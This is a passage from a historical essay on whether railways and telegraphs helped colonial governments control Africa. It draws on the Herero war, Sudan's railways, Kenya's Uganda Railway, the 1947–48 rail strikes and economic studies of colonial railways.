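In late July two questions in Parliament, recorded in Hansard, showed how the shortage was limiting operations. One MP asked whether fresh troops could wait at the ends of the railways until there was food for them to go further. The next day another warned that the fighting in the Matopos might drag on unless someone found transport to feed reinforcements. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, replied that officials were "straining every nerve". He was asking about camels but did not expect them to work.

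Rhodes opened peace talks with Ndebele leaders in the hills that August. The company had little prospect of feeding a much larger army, and it had other reasons to negotiate, including the cost of the war.

Chamberlain also reported that on 20 June the rails extended 53½ miles north of Mafeking, about a tenth of the way to Bulawayo. The company had a strong reason to build quickly because its oxen had died. The line reached Bulawayo sixteen months later, in October 1897. The builders averaged about nine-tenths of a mile a day over that period, nearly three times the pace of the Uganda Railway.

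### South West Africa in 1904: a railway under attack

German South West Africa provides the best test of a railway, because the government already had one when the Herero rose. The line ran 382 km from Swakopmund, on the coast, to Windhoek, the capital. Its rails were only 60 cm apart, it climbed more than 1,600 metres, and many of its engines were out of order. In peacetime four trains a week ran in each direction, and the journey took two days.

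Fighting began at Okahandja, on the railway north of Windhoek, on 12 January 1904. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, and most of his 700 or so soldiers were far to the south, putting down another revolt. A force that left Swakopmund the same day reached the fort at Okahandja in three days. Herero fighters tore up track and destroyed bridges near the town, and turned back several attempts to reopen the line. Jones explains in *The Battle of Okahandja* that no supplies or reinforcements could reach Windhoek by rail while the Herero held the town. Captain Victor Franke attacked on 28 January and drove them off.

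Floods did at least as much damage as the Herero. Kalb, in *Access and Destruction*, describes how heavy rain carried away embankments and bridges whose builders had not allowed for such flows, as had happened on Kitchener's Nile line in 1896. Sailors from the gunboat *Habicht* helped to reopen the track, sometimes under fire, but some repairs washed out again. On one damaged five-kilometre stretch, they left the engine behind and pushed the wagons across by hand, one at a time, in the dark.

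The railway was cut for about two weeks or a little more, too short to starve the garrisons. The army kept a year's food in its stations, most of which also controlled a water supply. To bring down the government, the Herero would have had to keep the railway closed for many months or take the forts.

Once trains were running again, the bottlenecks were at the two ends of the line. At Swakopmund, sand washed out by the floods began to block the landing pier. Kalb reports that by September boats could use it for only four or five hours a day, instead of twelve to fourteen. Crews brought horses and oxen ashore on rafts, landing up to 326 animals in a day.

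Inland, ox-wagons carried everything for the army. The Herero had gathered at the Waterberg, a plateau well beyond the railway, and the Germans took three months to get there. Wagons covered 15 to 20 km a day, and the drivers and escorts ate part of the load, as porters did. A British observer quoted by Kalb noted that "the more troops that are sent out, the more transport they want".

Trotha, who had led the campaign against Makunganya, took command in June 1904. He attacked at the Waterberg on 11 August and later issued an order to kill or drive out all the Herero. The Germans then used prisoners to make up for a shortage of machines and animals. Prisoners unloaded ships and built railways, and teams of eight women pulled loaded carts from Swakopmund to a depot nine or ten kilometres away. Kalb puts the deaths at 7,682 among some 17,000 people held in the colony's camps between October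 1904 and March 1907, or 45 per cent.

### How the governments managed without their lines

The table leaves out Kilwa in 1894, where the lack of troops mattered more than the broken wire.

| War and route | What stopped working | For how long | What the government used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maji Maji, Kilwa to Dar es Salaam | Telegraph | A few days at a time | Ships and quick repairs |
| Maji Maji, Kilwa to Lindi | Telegraph | Ten months | A government steamer |
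| Ndebele rising, Mafeking to Bulawayo | Most ox transport | Much of 1896 | Mules and the few wagons that got through |
| Herero war, Swakopmund to Windhoek | Railway | About two weeks or more | Food stores, and troops on foot and horseback |

Railways and telegraphs made repression faster. Götzen could send soldiers on the day he heard of the rising, while the Rhodesian authorities had troops they could not feed. The Germans also used scarce soldiers to guard the northern telegraph and the Windhoek railway, which suggests they saw these lines as more than a convenience.

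However, none of these governments fell because it lost a line. Each kept its forts and its access to a port, and each was backed by a European state that could send more soldiers. Even Bulawayo, far inland, had friendly territory to the south. No government lost its railway, telegraph and ports together, so these cases are better evidence that colonial rule needed some link with the outside than that it needed any particular railway or telegraph line.

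### What the rebels knew about the wires

The timing of the attacks suggests that some rebels knew what a telegraph did. In 1894 Makunganya's men wrecked Kilwa's only telegraph line just before they attacked the town. In 1905 the telegraph failed on the day the first reports of violence reached Kilwa. But the line ran past the foot of the Matumbi Hills, so rebels may have cut it simply because it was the nearest government property.

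People damaged the lines partly to get metal. Nandi raiders had taken wire for ornaments, and Larson notes that the Maji Maji rebels often made weapons from metal parts of the line, though not from the poles, which they could not work. The rebels also smashed the insulators, which the demand for metal alone does not explain.

The historian Gilbert Gwassa collected oral accounts in the region in 1967. People told him that the rebels had used special messengers to carry intelligence, and that their reports were called *simu za midomo*, "mouth telegrams". Larson thinks the rebels may have been imitating the German system. If they used the name at the time, they understood that the wire carried news, but Gwassa recorded it more than sixty years later, and it could have come into use after the war. The rebels also had lookouts on the hilltops, who signalled to men waiting in ambush that troops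 were coming.

Africans were operating the telegraph at Kilwa by 1901, so some people on the coast certainly knew how it worked. Larson also mentions a 1909 history of the war, which suggests that rebels sometimes used the telephone to plan the rising.

Larson offers another explanation, which he calls speculation because no rebel left an account of his reasons. Officials had warned people for years not to touch the telegraph. He suggests that rebels did not need to know what the wire did because the government had told them how much it mattered. If he is right, the march from Lindi after Makunganya's defeat may have helped make the line a target.

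The Herero left clearer evidence of how they saw the railway. Kalb quotes words that Moses Maharero passed on from his great-grandfather Samuel, the Herero paramount chief in 1904: "the whole war is just coming from Swakopmund". The wording may have changed as the family handed it down over several generations, but it accurately describes the German supply line.

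## 1899 to 1956: ruling along the railways and beyond their reach

Kitchener's railway reached the Blue Nile opposite Khartoum on the last day of 1899, about five weeks after the Khalifa's death. Britain and Egypt now ruled Sudan jointly, with British officials in nearly all the senior posts. Two years later the Uganda Railway reached Lake Victoria. Existing trade could not sustain either line, and both governments spent the next decades looking for more traffic.

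### Sudan: from supply line to export line

Early trains took 55 hours to cover the roughly 575 miles between Wadi Halfa and Khartoum, and later ones took 34. A column marching 20 km a day would have needed more than six weeks. Goods from an Egyptian port, however, still changed transport four times on the way to Khartoum, according to Farnworth's *Sudan*.

The government solved this by building a line from the Nile to the Red Sea, the route that Lucas and Aird had abandoned in 1885. The first train from Khartoum reached Suakin on 16 October 1905, and by the end of the year a connection ran to the site of Port Sudan, which had a better harbour. Khartoum was now about 490 miles by rail from a seaport, instead of some 1,350 miles by train and boat from Cairo. This time the conquest had made the railway possible. The engineers had to cut through a kilometre of granite, but unlike their predecessors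 they hardly needed protection.

| Opened | Line | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1899 | Atbara to the Blue Nile opposite Khartoum | Government traffic |
| 1905 | Nile valley to Suakin and Port Sudan | Imports and exports |
| 1909–11 | Khartoum to Sennar | The Gezira, later the main cotton area |
| 1912 | Sennar to El Obeid | Gum arabic |
| 1920s | Red Sea line to Kassala, Gedaref and Sennar | Cotton and grain |

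Most of the later dates come from Grace's Guide's *Sudan Railways*, which also gives the system's 1910 length as 1,040 miles. In 1906 the railway moved its headquarters and workshops from Wadi Halfa to Atbara, close to the junction of the Nile and Red Sea lines. The move made it easier to run trains but gathered a large part of the skilled workforce in one town. An early sign of the risk came in August 1924, when the Egyptian army's Railway Battalion, which helped maintain the track, rioted at Atbara and the government sent it back to Egypt.

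Receipts on the line to Khartoum first exceeded spending in 1913, according to Farnworth. Egypt stopped subsidising Sudan's budget at about the same time. The government had needed Egyptian taxpayers' money for some fourteen years after the conquest, which suggests that its control was limited, if taxation is a test of control.

Cotton later made the railway much more important to the government's income. The Gezira, the plain between the Blue and White Niles, had trains from 1909, but large-scale irrigation began only after the Sennar dam opened in 1925. By the late 1940s cotton exports were the government's main source of revenue (Curless 2012, *Economic Development, Labour Policy, and Trade Unions in the Sudan, 1898-1958*). Nearly all of that cotton had to reach Port Sudan by rail.

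### The conquest of Darfur

Sultan Ali Dinar had ruled Darfur, in the far west, since 1898 and paid a small tribute to Khartoum. During the First World War he renounced his allegiance, and British officials feared he would join the Ottomans. In March 1916 about 2,000 soldiers under Lieutenant-Colonel Philip Kelly crossed into Darfur. They defeated the sultan's army near the village of Beringia on 22 May and entered El Fasher, his capital, the next day. A government force killed Ali Dinar in November.

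The rails ended at El Obeid, more than 300 miles short of El Fasher, so the railway removed only about a third of the overland distance from the White Nile. That third still mattered, because in 1883 the Mahdists had destroyed an Egyptian army of some 10,000 men that was marching from the Nile towards El Obeid, short of water. Kelly's men, guns and four aircraft could start from a working railway station. Beyond it the army relied on camels, a few lorries and the wells along the road, which an advance party had to seize before the main column could move.

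Five years later the government nearly lost a district it had supposedly conquered. In September 1921 several thousand followers of the religious leader Abdullahi al-Suhayni attacked the post at Nyala, in southern Darfur, and killed the British district commissioner. The surviving garrison held the post. Darfur had no railway until after independence, when the national government extended the line to Nyala.

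### Where the army kept fighting

The Khedive's Sudan Medal of 1910 gives a rough count of later campaigns. It came with sixteen clasps, metal bars worn on the ribbon, each for service in a particular expedition between 1910 and early 1922.

| Region | Clasps | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Sudan | 8 | None before independence |
| Darfur | 4 | None before independence |
| Nuba Mountains and southern Kordofan | 4 | El Obeid line to the north, from 1912 |
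| Nile valley, Gezira and Red Sea coast | 0 | Main lines |

The clasps are only limited evidence that the army fought where there were no trains. They record only the campaigns that the army chose to reward, two of the four for Darfur are for the conquest itself, and the list starts too late to include the best-known revolt in the Gezira.

Abd al-Qadir Muhammad Imam, known as Wad Habuba, was a former Mahdist with a grievance over land. In late April 1908 his followers killed a British deputy inspector and an Egyptian official, then attacked the troops who came after them. The government captured and hanged him within about three weeks. His district was far closer to the railway than any part of the south, but trains did not cross the Blue Nile until the following year. Soldiers could reach him quickly because the Khartoum garrison was only a few days' march away and steamers ran on the river.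 The quick response is therefore weak evidence about railways, although it fits the wider argument about response time.

The Nuer, a cattle-keeping people in the swamps and grasslands of the upper Nile, resisted for much longer. A column burned the village of the prophet Ngundeng in 1902, and expeditions against various Nuer groups followed in 1913–14, 1917 and 1919–20. In December 1927 Nuer killed Captain Vere Fergusson, a district commissioner. The government then sent troops, as well as aircraft that bombed villages and herds. In February 1929 soldiers killed Ngundeng's son Guek, whom officials regarded as the leader of the resistance. Large-scale fighting was over by 1930.

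The fighting over those thirty years was intermittent. Many Nuer dealt peacefully with officials for years at a time, and some expeditions followed cattle raids between the Nuer and their Dinka neighbours. Even so, no group near the northern railway fought the government over such a long period.

### Railways, rivers or something else?

Once work parties had cleared the floating vegetation that blocked the White Nile, steamers could reach Nuer country by several channels. It had better access by boat than most of the south, so lack of river transport is a poor explanation for the Nuer case. The difficulty was moving inland from the riverbank. The land floods for about half the year, so the army mostly campaigned between December and May, and people could move their herds out of reach. A railway on the riverbank would have had the same problem.

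Political organisation probably mattered more. The Zande kingdoms, in the south-west, were further from the Nile than the Nuer, but government troops fatally wounded King Yambio in 1905 and his kingdom soon came under government control. The Nuer had no king whose death or surrender could end resistance among all of them. Prophets like Guek influenced only some groups, and each group could decide for itself whether to fight.

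The Nuba Mountains lay within about 100 miles of the El Obeid railway, but the army fought there in 1914 and 1915 and again in the winter of 1917–18. The Nuba lived in many small communities on steep hills with caves and springs. Trains could bring soldiers to the nearest station sooner, but not up into the hills. The Nuba held out even though the railway was fairly close, while the Zande had no railway near them and lost quickly, so distance from the track cannot be the main explanation in either case.

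The government also neglected the south. *Sudan*, Ibrahim's study of the labour movement, describes the "Closed District" policy, under which officials restricted contact between northerners and the south, as well as parts of Darfur, the Nuba Mountains and the Blue Nile region. These are largely the same places listed in the campaigns. Most of the campaigns came before the formal policy, so the resistance may have encouraged officials to keep these regions separate and cheap to run. Neglect better explains why the south remained poor after the fighting stopped.

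Officials' arguments about pay show how they justified this. In 1950 the government set pay for the best local artisans in the south at about 75 per cent of the scale for second-class artisans in the north. The next year, a commission argued that higher wages would cause unemployment and that workers might waste the money on luxuries. In the Zande country the government did set up a cotton scheme with its own mill at Anzara. Transport costs cannot explain why, as Ibrahim notes, cloth from the mill cost 20 per cent more there than in Khartoum, hundreds of miles away.

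By the time Sudan gained self-rule in 1954 it had 3,104 km of railway, according to The Niles, a magazine about Sudan and South Sudan. None of it was in the south. The first line into the region, to Wau, came after independence. In August 1955 southern soldiers at Torit mutinied rather than move north, and the government flew in northern troops, using aircraft to move soldiers as Kitchener had used railways. The troops reached the southern towns quickly, but many mutineers escaped into the bush, and a civil war developed that lasted until 1972.

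Southern Sudan is therefore weak evidence for the effect of missing railways. It also differed from the north in climate, political organisation, wages and government attention, and these differences reinforced one another. Economists have since used statistics from other colonies to try to separate such effects.

### Kenya: a capital, settlers and a bill for London

In 1902 the British government transferred Uganda's eastern province to the East Africa Protectorate, which put the whole Uganda Railway under one administration. Three years later the protectorate's government began moving from Mombasa to Nairobi, which had grown up around a railway depot on a plain with no port, navigable river or older town. From Nairobi, officials could reach the coast or Lake Victoria by train.

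The government wanted European farmers along the line partly to supply it with freight. The Encyclopaedia Britannica credits the railway with opening land for settlers and making a prosperous colony of what people had regarded as little better than a desert, but it omits those who already lived there. Officials gave the best-placed highlands to Europeans and confined Africans to reserves, as they had done with the Nandi. Several later branch lines also ran through settler districts.

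A hut tax began in 1901, and a poll tax was in place by 1910. Trains made taxation more effective by giving people a market for crops and a way to reach paid work. *Migrant Luo rail and port workers and the cartographies of colonial Mombasa* (Okelo, 2025) reports that the lake region became the main source of labour for Mombasa's railway and harbour, and that Luo men were moving to the port within the first decade of the century. Collection still depended on chiefs and district officers, who worked mostly away from the track.

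The line's working surplus rose by about a third in 1906–07, to £76,000. The Encyclopaedia Britannica calls this a fair return, but it covered less than a quarter of the annual payment on the capital. British taxpayers made that payment, so the settlers got a trunk railway without paying to build it.

The railway made it much cheaper for Britain to stay in Uganda, but Britain had already governed there for more than seven years, and survived a mutiny, before trains reached the lake. The encyclopaedia therefore overstates the burden of transport costs from the coast when it adds that they had made occupying and developing Uganda "almost impossible" before the railway.

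### German raids on the Uganda Railway

During the First World War the Uganda Railway supplied the British forces near the German border, and well over a hundred miles of the line lay within a few days' march of it. Early in the war German troops occupied Taveta, about 70 miles from the line at Voi. Small German parties crossed the dry thorn bush from the area around Kilimanjaro, blew up bridges and laid mines that derailed trains, most often in 1915.

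A German raiding party could carry enough dynamite to wreck an engine, but it also had to carry its water and could not stay near the track. Repair gangs could come by train. The British put trucks loaded with sand in front of the engines to set off mines, cleared bush beside the line and spread soldiers along it. Traffic slowed and sometimes stopped, but the Germans never closed the railway for long.

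The raids hurt the British more by diverting troops than by damaging track, since soldiers guarding bridges could not fight at the front. Despite the raids, engineers began a military branch from Voi towards Taveta in 1915, and in March 1916 it helped to supply the offensive that drove the Germans from Kilimanjaro.

### Mombasa, January 1947

Mombasa handled the overseas trade of Kenya and Uganda, and its dockers had struck several times before the Second World War. Prices rose faster than wages during the war. In 1948 the average African worker in Kenya earned $73 a year, compared with $1,739 for the average European.

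On 13 January 1947, the day after a mass meeting on a football field, dockers and railwaymen stopped work. More than 15,000 of the city's estimated 20,000 workers joined the strike, which lasted twelve days, according to Zeleza (1995) in *The Moral Economy of Working Class Struggle*. No union had planned the strike. The African Workers' Union was formed at another meeting on the first afternoon, and Chege Kibachia, a 28-year-old clothing salesman, became its executive officer two days later.

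The port was easy to stop because it occupied a small area on a small island, and most workers lived in the same neighbourhood. It also relied heavily on casual labourers, who were used to days without pay and had no permanent job to lose. Wives brought food in from the countryside, and neighbours took in families who could not pay their rent. Some strikers threatened or beat men who kept working.

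The government declared the strike illegal, and the police had arrested 421 people by the third day. The government brought in five companies of the King's African Rifles and used more than 800 European volunteers and about 700 Italian internees to keep a few essential services going. Officials understood that the strikers also depended on the railway. An aircraft dropped 10,000 leaflets over a crowd of strikers. The leaflets carried a question about whether food grew in Mombasa and a reminder that the government and the railway brought it.

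Eliud Mathu, the first African member of Kenya's Legislative Council, persuaded the strikers to return on 25 January with a promise that the government would settle their grievances within three months. The government immediately denied the promise. A tribunal then awarded a 10 per cent rise to the lowest-paid monthly workers in government, the railway, the port and a few large companies. Zeleza records that in April 80 per cent of the monthly workers refused the money because the award excluded so many people, but by the end of May only 40 per cent were still refusing. The final award in June raised the pay of casual workers too. The union was gone by the following year, and the government had brought in a Scottish trade unionist to promote organisations that would stay out of politics.

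### The railways of French West Africa, 1947 to 1948

Nine months later a much longer strike began on all the railways of French West Africa, including the Dakar–Niger line, which ran inland from Senegal to what is now Mali. The railways employed 478 Europeans, 1,729 Africans in permanent grades and 15,726 "auxiliaries". They could dismiss auxiliaries for minor offences and gave them no housing, although most auxiliaries worked there for years. The union, under Ibrahima Sarr, wanted a single pay scale for Africans and Europeans and permanent status for the auxiliaries.

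Some 17,000 railwaymen and 2,000 dock workers walked out on 10 October 1947. Cooper (1996), in *'Our Strike'*, found from labour inspectorate reports that only 38 Africans were at work three weeks later. Sarr had toured the lines beforehand and timed the strike for the end of the harvest, when food was plentiful. A workers' co-operative had stocked up and sold to strikers on credit. Merchants lent lorries and gave money, and many men returned to their villages to farm or fish.

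The administration waited a month before it tried to replace the strikers. By 2 January 1948 it had hired 2,416 new workers, and 836 strikers had returned. The shortage was worst among drivers and other running staff on the Dakar–Niger line, where fewer than a sixth of the posts were filled. Sailors sent to work the docks in the Ivory Coast had never driven the equipment, and they left after a month, just as they were getting used to it. About 300 railwaymen came from France, but the drivers among them did not know the steam engines still in use in Africa.

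The table gives Cooper's figures for staff on 1 February 1948 as a share of the number needed, and for traffic in mid-February as a share of the recent average.

| Line | Staff | Passengers | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dakar–Niger | 32% | 12% | 43% |
| Conakry–Niger | 54% | 20% | 48% |
| Benin–Niger | 16% | 10% | 30% |

The strike did not stop every train. If a train needed five people in particular posts, and each post had a 32 per cent chance of being filled, all five would be filled only about once in 300 attempts. Managers did far better than this by cancelling most passenger trains and using the available staff to move freight. Even so, after four months the Dakar–Niger line was carrying less than half its usual goods.

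The Ivory Coast railwaymen went back to work on 5 January, apparently under pressure from their own politicians. The rest held out until 19 March, 161 days after the strike began. A new high commissioner, Paul Béchard, had offered terms the government could have offered months earlier. Nobody would be punished, pay would rise by 20 per cent, and auxiliaries would get their jobs back, subject to later staff cuts. Many auxiliaries would also become permanent. The administration kept its unequal allowances and refused to guarantee housing for everyone.

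### Atbara and the Sudan Railways

Sudanese railway employees founded the Workers' Affairs Association in 1946. In July 1947 police arrested its leaders during a march in Atbara, and the railwaymen struck for about ten days before the government agreed to recognise the association. More strikes followed in 1948. According to Curless, they delayed cotton exports, severely restricted the movement of other essential goods and made officials fear a wider anti-colonial protest.

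Marxists Internet Archive's *Middle East History* says the union had more than 20,000 members and describes a 33-day strike. This was almost certainly the strike of March and April 1948, which won partial concessions on pay. *Middle East History* dates it to 1946, but that must be too early, as Curless puts the campaign in 1947 and 1948. The government also legalised trade unions in 1948, on terms that many members disliked. They held a one-day protest strike on 15 March 1949, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1949).

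On 5 March 1950 an estimated 50,000 people began a three-day strike to support railwaymen who wanted a 75 per cent pay rise. All transport in Sudan stopped, according to The Press' *Three-Day Strike in Sudan* (1950). Railwaymen struck again in April 1951, during a four-day general strike mentioned in Hansard (1951). In June police in Khartoum and Omdurman refused duty for several days. This was potentially worse than a rail strike, because the government relied on the police when other workers went on strike.

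### Why strikes lasted longer than sabotage

The Herero had closed the Windhoek railway for about two weeks in 1904, while the West African strike disrupted a far larger network for more than five months. Rebels and raiders damaged a few places at a time, which a gang with rails, timber and an escort could repair. Strikers left the track intact, but the drivers, firemen and repair crews all went home. A government then had no single place to send soldiers, as it did when a bridge was broken, and few soldiers could drive a train.

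Strikers also kept their food supply, which rebels often lost. The Germans had burned crops during the Maji Maji war until people starved. In 1947 the villages that fed the railwaymen were peaceful, so the French government could not treat them as enemy territory. Sarr told his followers to stay at home and avoid sabotage, which gave the authorities little excuse to use force.

Force had worked in 1938, when troops shot dead six striking auxiliaries at Thiès, the main railway centre in Senegal, and the labour movement stayed quiet until the end of the war. By 1947 the government had become less willing to shoot, which added to the power the strikers had from their jobs. France had by then abolished forced labour in its colonies and recognised trade unions. Robert Delavignette, head of political affairs at the colonial ministry, warned that "the strong style directed at the strikers will not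 itself resolve the problem" if France seemed to be going back on those reforms.

The governments also needed the trains more than they had forty years earlier, when a garrison with a year's food could wait for a bridge to reopen. Now, when the trains stopped, governments that depended on cotton revenue lost money while the bales sat in warehouses, and shops ran short across whole colonies.

Both sides in a strike could get something they wanted. Rebels usually wanted the government gone, so officials had little to offer them. The railwaymen wanted the railway to keep running, but with better pay and equal treatment. They won much of this in French West Africa and some of it in Mombasa and Sudan, but no colonial government fell because of these strikes. Sudan became independent on 1 January 1956 after negotiations in which Egypt's rivalry with Britain also played a large part.

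The new rulers also depended on railwaymen. Sarr had never served the twenty-day sentence that a French court gave him for leading the strike, but he went to prison after independence, when his political allies fell out with Senegal's president. In Sudan, Salah Khalifa, a railway worker for more than twenty years, told The Niles that Jaafar Nimeiry's government, in power from 1969 to 1985, had let the railway decline because it feared strikes. Poor management and shortages of spare parts also caused much of the decline, but thousands of experienced workers lost their jobs in the conflict between politicians and the unions.

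## 1981 to 2026: how historians and economists have tested the claim

Historians of empire long argued mainly about motives, such as rivalry between European states or the search for markets. Daniel Headrick, a historian at Roosevelt University, asked instead how Europeans had conquered so much of Africa and Asia so quickly. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981) he divided the process into three stages and credited different inventions at each.

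| Stage | What Europeans were doing | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration | Exploring and setting up the first posts | River steamers, quinine against malaria |
| Conquest | Defeating local states | Quick-firing rifles, machine guns |
| Consolidation | Tying the colony to the European economy | Steamship lines, the Suez Canal, submarine cables, railways |

In Headrick's scheme, weapons won the conquest and railways came afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with Churchill's claim that the railway conquered the Khalifa. The scheme also only partly supports the idea that railways made control last, because its third stage mainly concerns how trains, ships and cables made a colony economically worth keeping, rather than how they helped feed garrisons and defeat revolts.

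Headrick had already made the argument in a 1979 journal article. *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of that article, describes weapons as the direct means of conquest. Gunmakers first improved the muzzle-loader with percussion caps, rifling and better bullets, then replaced it with breech-loaders and finally the Maxim gun. African and Asian armies usually attacked, which suited these weapons. Guerrillas, and groups that obtained European guns, were much harder to defeat. This matters for colonial control because governments trying to hold land often faced guerrillas.

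In *The Tentacles of Progress*, Headrick (1988) argued that Europeans brought railways, telegraphs and experts to their colonies but kept technical education to themselves, so the colonies became underdeveloped instead of industrial. Yet Africans operated the telegraph at Kilwa and drove trains in French West Africa, which suggests that Europeans guarded the design and management of the lines more closely than their daily operation.

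### Herbst's objection and Headrick's best reply

The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst argued in *States and Power in Africa* (2000) that colonial governments had little power over most of the land they claimed, mainly because so few people lived there. For example, a station that could control everything within 40 km would cover about 5,000 square kilometres. It could tax 250,000 people if 50 lived in each square kilometre, but only 25,000 if 5 did, for much the same spending on soldiers and food.

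GSDRC, a research service on governance, summarises Herbst as arguing that a state's borders before colonial rule lay where its power ended, while colonial borders showed how far rulers thought their power should reach. The governments that took over at independence kept the colonial borders. In a review of Herbst's book, Samii notes its finding that most of their leaders also failed to "broadcast power" beyond the big cities on coasts and rivers. Herbst attributed this partly to how cheaply Europeans had governed.

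A defender of Headrick could accept nearly all of this. If colonial power was strong near ports, railways and capitals and weak elsewhere, transport was probably one reason. The low cost of conquest also supports Headrick's case, because steamers and machine guns let governments take territory they would never have fought an expensive war for. But the places with good transport also had officials, traders and soldiers, so historians can't tell from the map which of these mattered. In Sudan, the Nuba held out close to a railway, and the Zande lost quickly despite being far from one.

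### Rulers, soldiers and bargains

Many historians give more credit to the Africans who worked with colonial governments. Ronald Robinson argued in 1972 that European empires depended on local collaborators, and that colonial rule ended when it ran out of them. Michelle Moyd's *Violent Intermediaries* (2014) follows the African soldiers of the Schutztruppe, who used their service to build households and gain social standing. *African Colonial States*, a survey chapter, finds that administration was far more diffuse and less coordinated in practice than in theory.

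German East Africa had so few German staff that officials had little choice but to rely on local leaders. Pierskalla, De Juan and Montgomery (2019), in *The Territorial Expansion of the Colonial State*, put the German administrative and military staff there at 403 in 1905. They give the colony's area as about 200,000 square kilometres, but their study grid covers more than a million, so there was roughly one German for every 2,500 square kilometres. The Germans let influential leaders govern their own people to some extent in return for obedience. These bargains often failed because officials misunderstood local politics, or because leaders underestimated how violently the Germans would respond to a challenge.

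Local networks can support a state without railways or much paperwork. *Problematizing state capacity* examines Rwanda, whose historical state expanded by merging with local lineages. Rwandans today obey rules more where the state's ties to those lineages are probably strongest. Measures of taxation and formal bureaucracy do not predict this difference.

Bargaining and transport could also reinforce each other. A chief who knew that troops could arrive within two days had more reason to keep an agreement than one who expected them in a month. To measure the railway's effect, a researcher would need to compare similar chiefs in similar districts, some near a line and some not.

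### Why a simple comparison misleads

Governments did not choose routes at random. Jedwab, Kerby and Moradi (2017), in *How colonial railroads defined Africa's economic geography*, studied the history of Africa's colonial railways and found three motives for building them: military control, mining and cash crops. Each gave the government an interest in certain places before the first train ran. A comparison of places with and without a railway therefore measures two things at once:

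observed difference = effect of the railway + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose that without a railway, a district with a gold mine would have a town of 5,000 people and a district without a mine would have a town of 1,000. If a railway to the mine adds 2,000 people, the towns differ by 6,000, three times the railway's true effect. When the outcome being measured is political control, the error can go in either direction. If a government builds a railway towards a rebellious district, there may be more revolts near the line than elsewhere, even if the trains help to put them down.

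One solution is to ignore the ends of the line and study the places in between. The British built the Uganda Railway to reach Lake Victoria, and it crossed Kenya because Kenya was on the way. Jedwab and his co-authors used the terrain and the construction costs in engineers' reports to calculate the cheapest route from Mombasa to Kisumu, and it closely matched the real one. Researchers can also compare places near such a calculated route, or near a straight line between the endpoints, with places further away. Local lobbying cannot have moved a line that depends only on its endpoints and the terrain. But ground that is easy to build a railway on may also be easy to farm or march across, so researchers still have to allow for terrain. A straight line avoids that problem but predicts the real route less well.

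Another solution is to look at routes that were planned but never built. If towns grew along these routes too, the railway was probably not the cause. Ghana, then the Gold Coast, had five such routes.

| Unbuilt route | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cape Coast–Kumasi, 1873 | Planned to carry troops against Asante; the war ended in 1874 |
| Saltpond–Kumasi, 1893 | Governor Griffith retired, and Governor Maxwell gave in to the gold-mining lobby, which wanted a line further west |
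| Apam–Kumasi and Accra–Kumasi | Maxwell died on his way to a conference in London about them |
| Accra–Kpong | Governor Hodgson left office before work began |

A governor's death is close to the kind of accident this method depends on. The mining lobby's success is weaker evidence because it reflected the value of the land. Kenya's unbuilt branch lines, proposed in 1926, are also weaker evidence because the government dropped them as too expensive or unlikely to pay.

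### What the railway did to Kenya

*History, Path Dependence and Development* (Jedwab, Kerby and Moradi 2014, a working paper; final version in the *Economic Journal*, 2017) is the fullest study of the Uganda Railway's effects. It divides Kenya into 473 areas, typically about 16 km across, and concentrates on 403 of them outside the arid north. Apart from a few towns on the coast, hardly any of these 403 areas had Europeans or towns in 1901, so the 1962 figures show where both had grown.

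Europeans settled within about 30 km of the track. Towns grew within 10 km, where the urban population in 1962 was 0.39 standard deviations higher than elsewhere. Jedwab and colleagues found no such effects along the unbuilt branches or the old explorers' routes from the coast to the lake once they left out places that were also close to the real railway.

The result for total population is weaker. More people lived within 20 km of the railway than further away, but many people also lived along the unbuilt routes, and comparing the two directly shows no effect. In the strictest test, which uses only 109 areas, the effect on towns is about the same size but no longer statistically significant. The railway clearly influenced where settlers went and towns grew, but it is less clear that it raised the total number of people living nearby.

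The working paper probably exaggerates how much the railway cut transport costs. It puts porterage at 11s. per ton-mile and the railway at 0.09s. At 11s., carrying a ton 600 miles would have cost £330, but other sources put the cost of carrying a ton to Uganda at £60 to £100. In 1907 the railway charged about 0.3s. per ton-mile for beer bound for Nairobi, so 0.09s. may have been a rate for bulky exports.

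The choice of porterage rate affects the argument that nobody could have exported coffee from around Nairobi before the railway. Coffee sold for about £65 a ton at Mombasa, 311 miles away. At 11s. per ton per mile, porterage would have cost £171 a ton, more than the coffee was worth. At the rates implied by the other sources, it would have cost between £31 and £52, so growers could have exported coffee, though for a poor return.

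### Cocoa, towns and the line to Kumasi

The first Ghanaian line ran from the coast to the gold mines. In *Colonial Investments and Long-Term Development in Africa*, Jedwab and Moradi say the British extended it to Kumasi for military reasons. Its largest measured effect was on cocoa. In *Revolutionizing Transport* (2012), they estimate that the colony's railways made possible a cocoa boom worth about 4.5 per cent of GDP in 1927. They found no similar effects along routes that were never built.

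McKenna's *The Railroad Age in Ghana* reports that the forest region gained 150 towns between 1901 and 1931, and that the share of its people living in towns rose by ten percentage points. Army recruits born near the lines after 1918 were also taller, a sign of better nutrition. Jedwab and Moradi's *The Permanent Effects of Transportation Revolutions in Poor Countries* (2016) found that the effects on where people live and work have lasted, even though the railways collapsed after independence.

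Later research has mostly pursued the same economic questions. Berha (2025), in *The Persistent Legacy*, compared land near colonial railways in 24 countries with land elsewhere, including land along unbuilt lines. Crop yields today are up to 8 per cent higher within 20 km of the old tracks. Jedwab and Storeygard, in *The Average and Heterogeneous Effects of Transportation Investments*, studied modern roads and dealt differently with the problem that routes are not chosen at random. They measured how cities responded to roads built far away. These roads improved the cities' access to markets, but the cities' residents were unlikely to have influenced them. Doubling a city's market access made it about 6 to 9 per cent larger after 30 years.

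None of these results measures political control. Britain put down the last Asante rising in 1900, three years before trains reached Kumasi. Asante did not rise again, but the railway was only one of many changes, and cocoa figures cannot show whether it prevented another revolt.

### Police stations in Kenya

Jedwab, Kerby and Moradi recorded one measure close to control, the location of police stations in 1962. Places near the railway were more likely to have a station, even after they allowed for total population, but the difference mostly disappeared once they also allowed for the number of Europeans. The simplest explanation is that the railway brought settlers and the government then sent police to protect them, although settlers may have preferred places that already had police.

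This evidence is harder to use because it dates from just after Kenya's Mau Mau emergency of 1952 to 1960, during which the government greatly expanded its police. The revolt was strongest in the central highlands, which had had a branch railway since before 1930. One of its main causes was that Europeans had taken land, much of which had become valuable because of the railway. The railway had therefore helped create the grievance, as well as helping the government bring in troops.

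### Where the Germans put their stations

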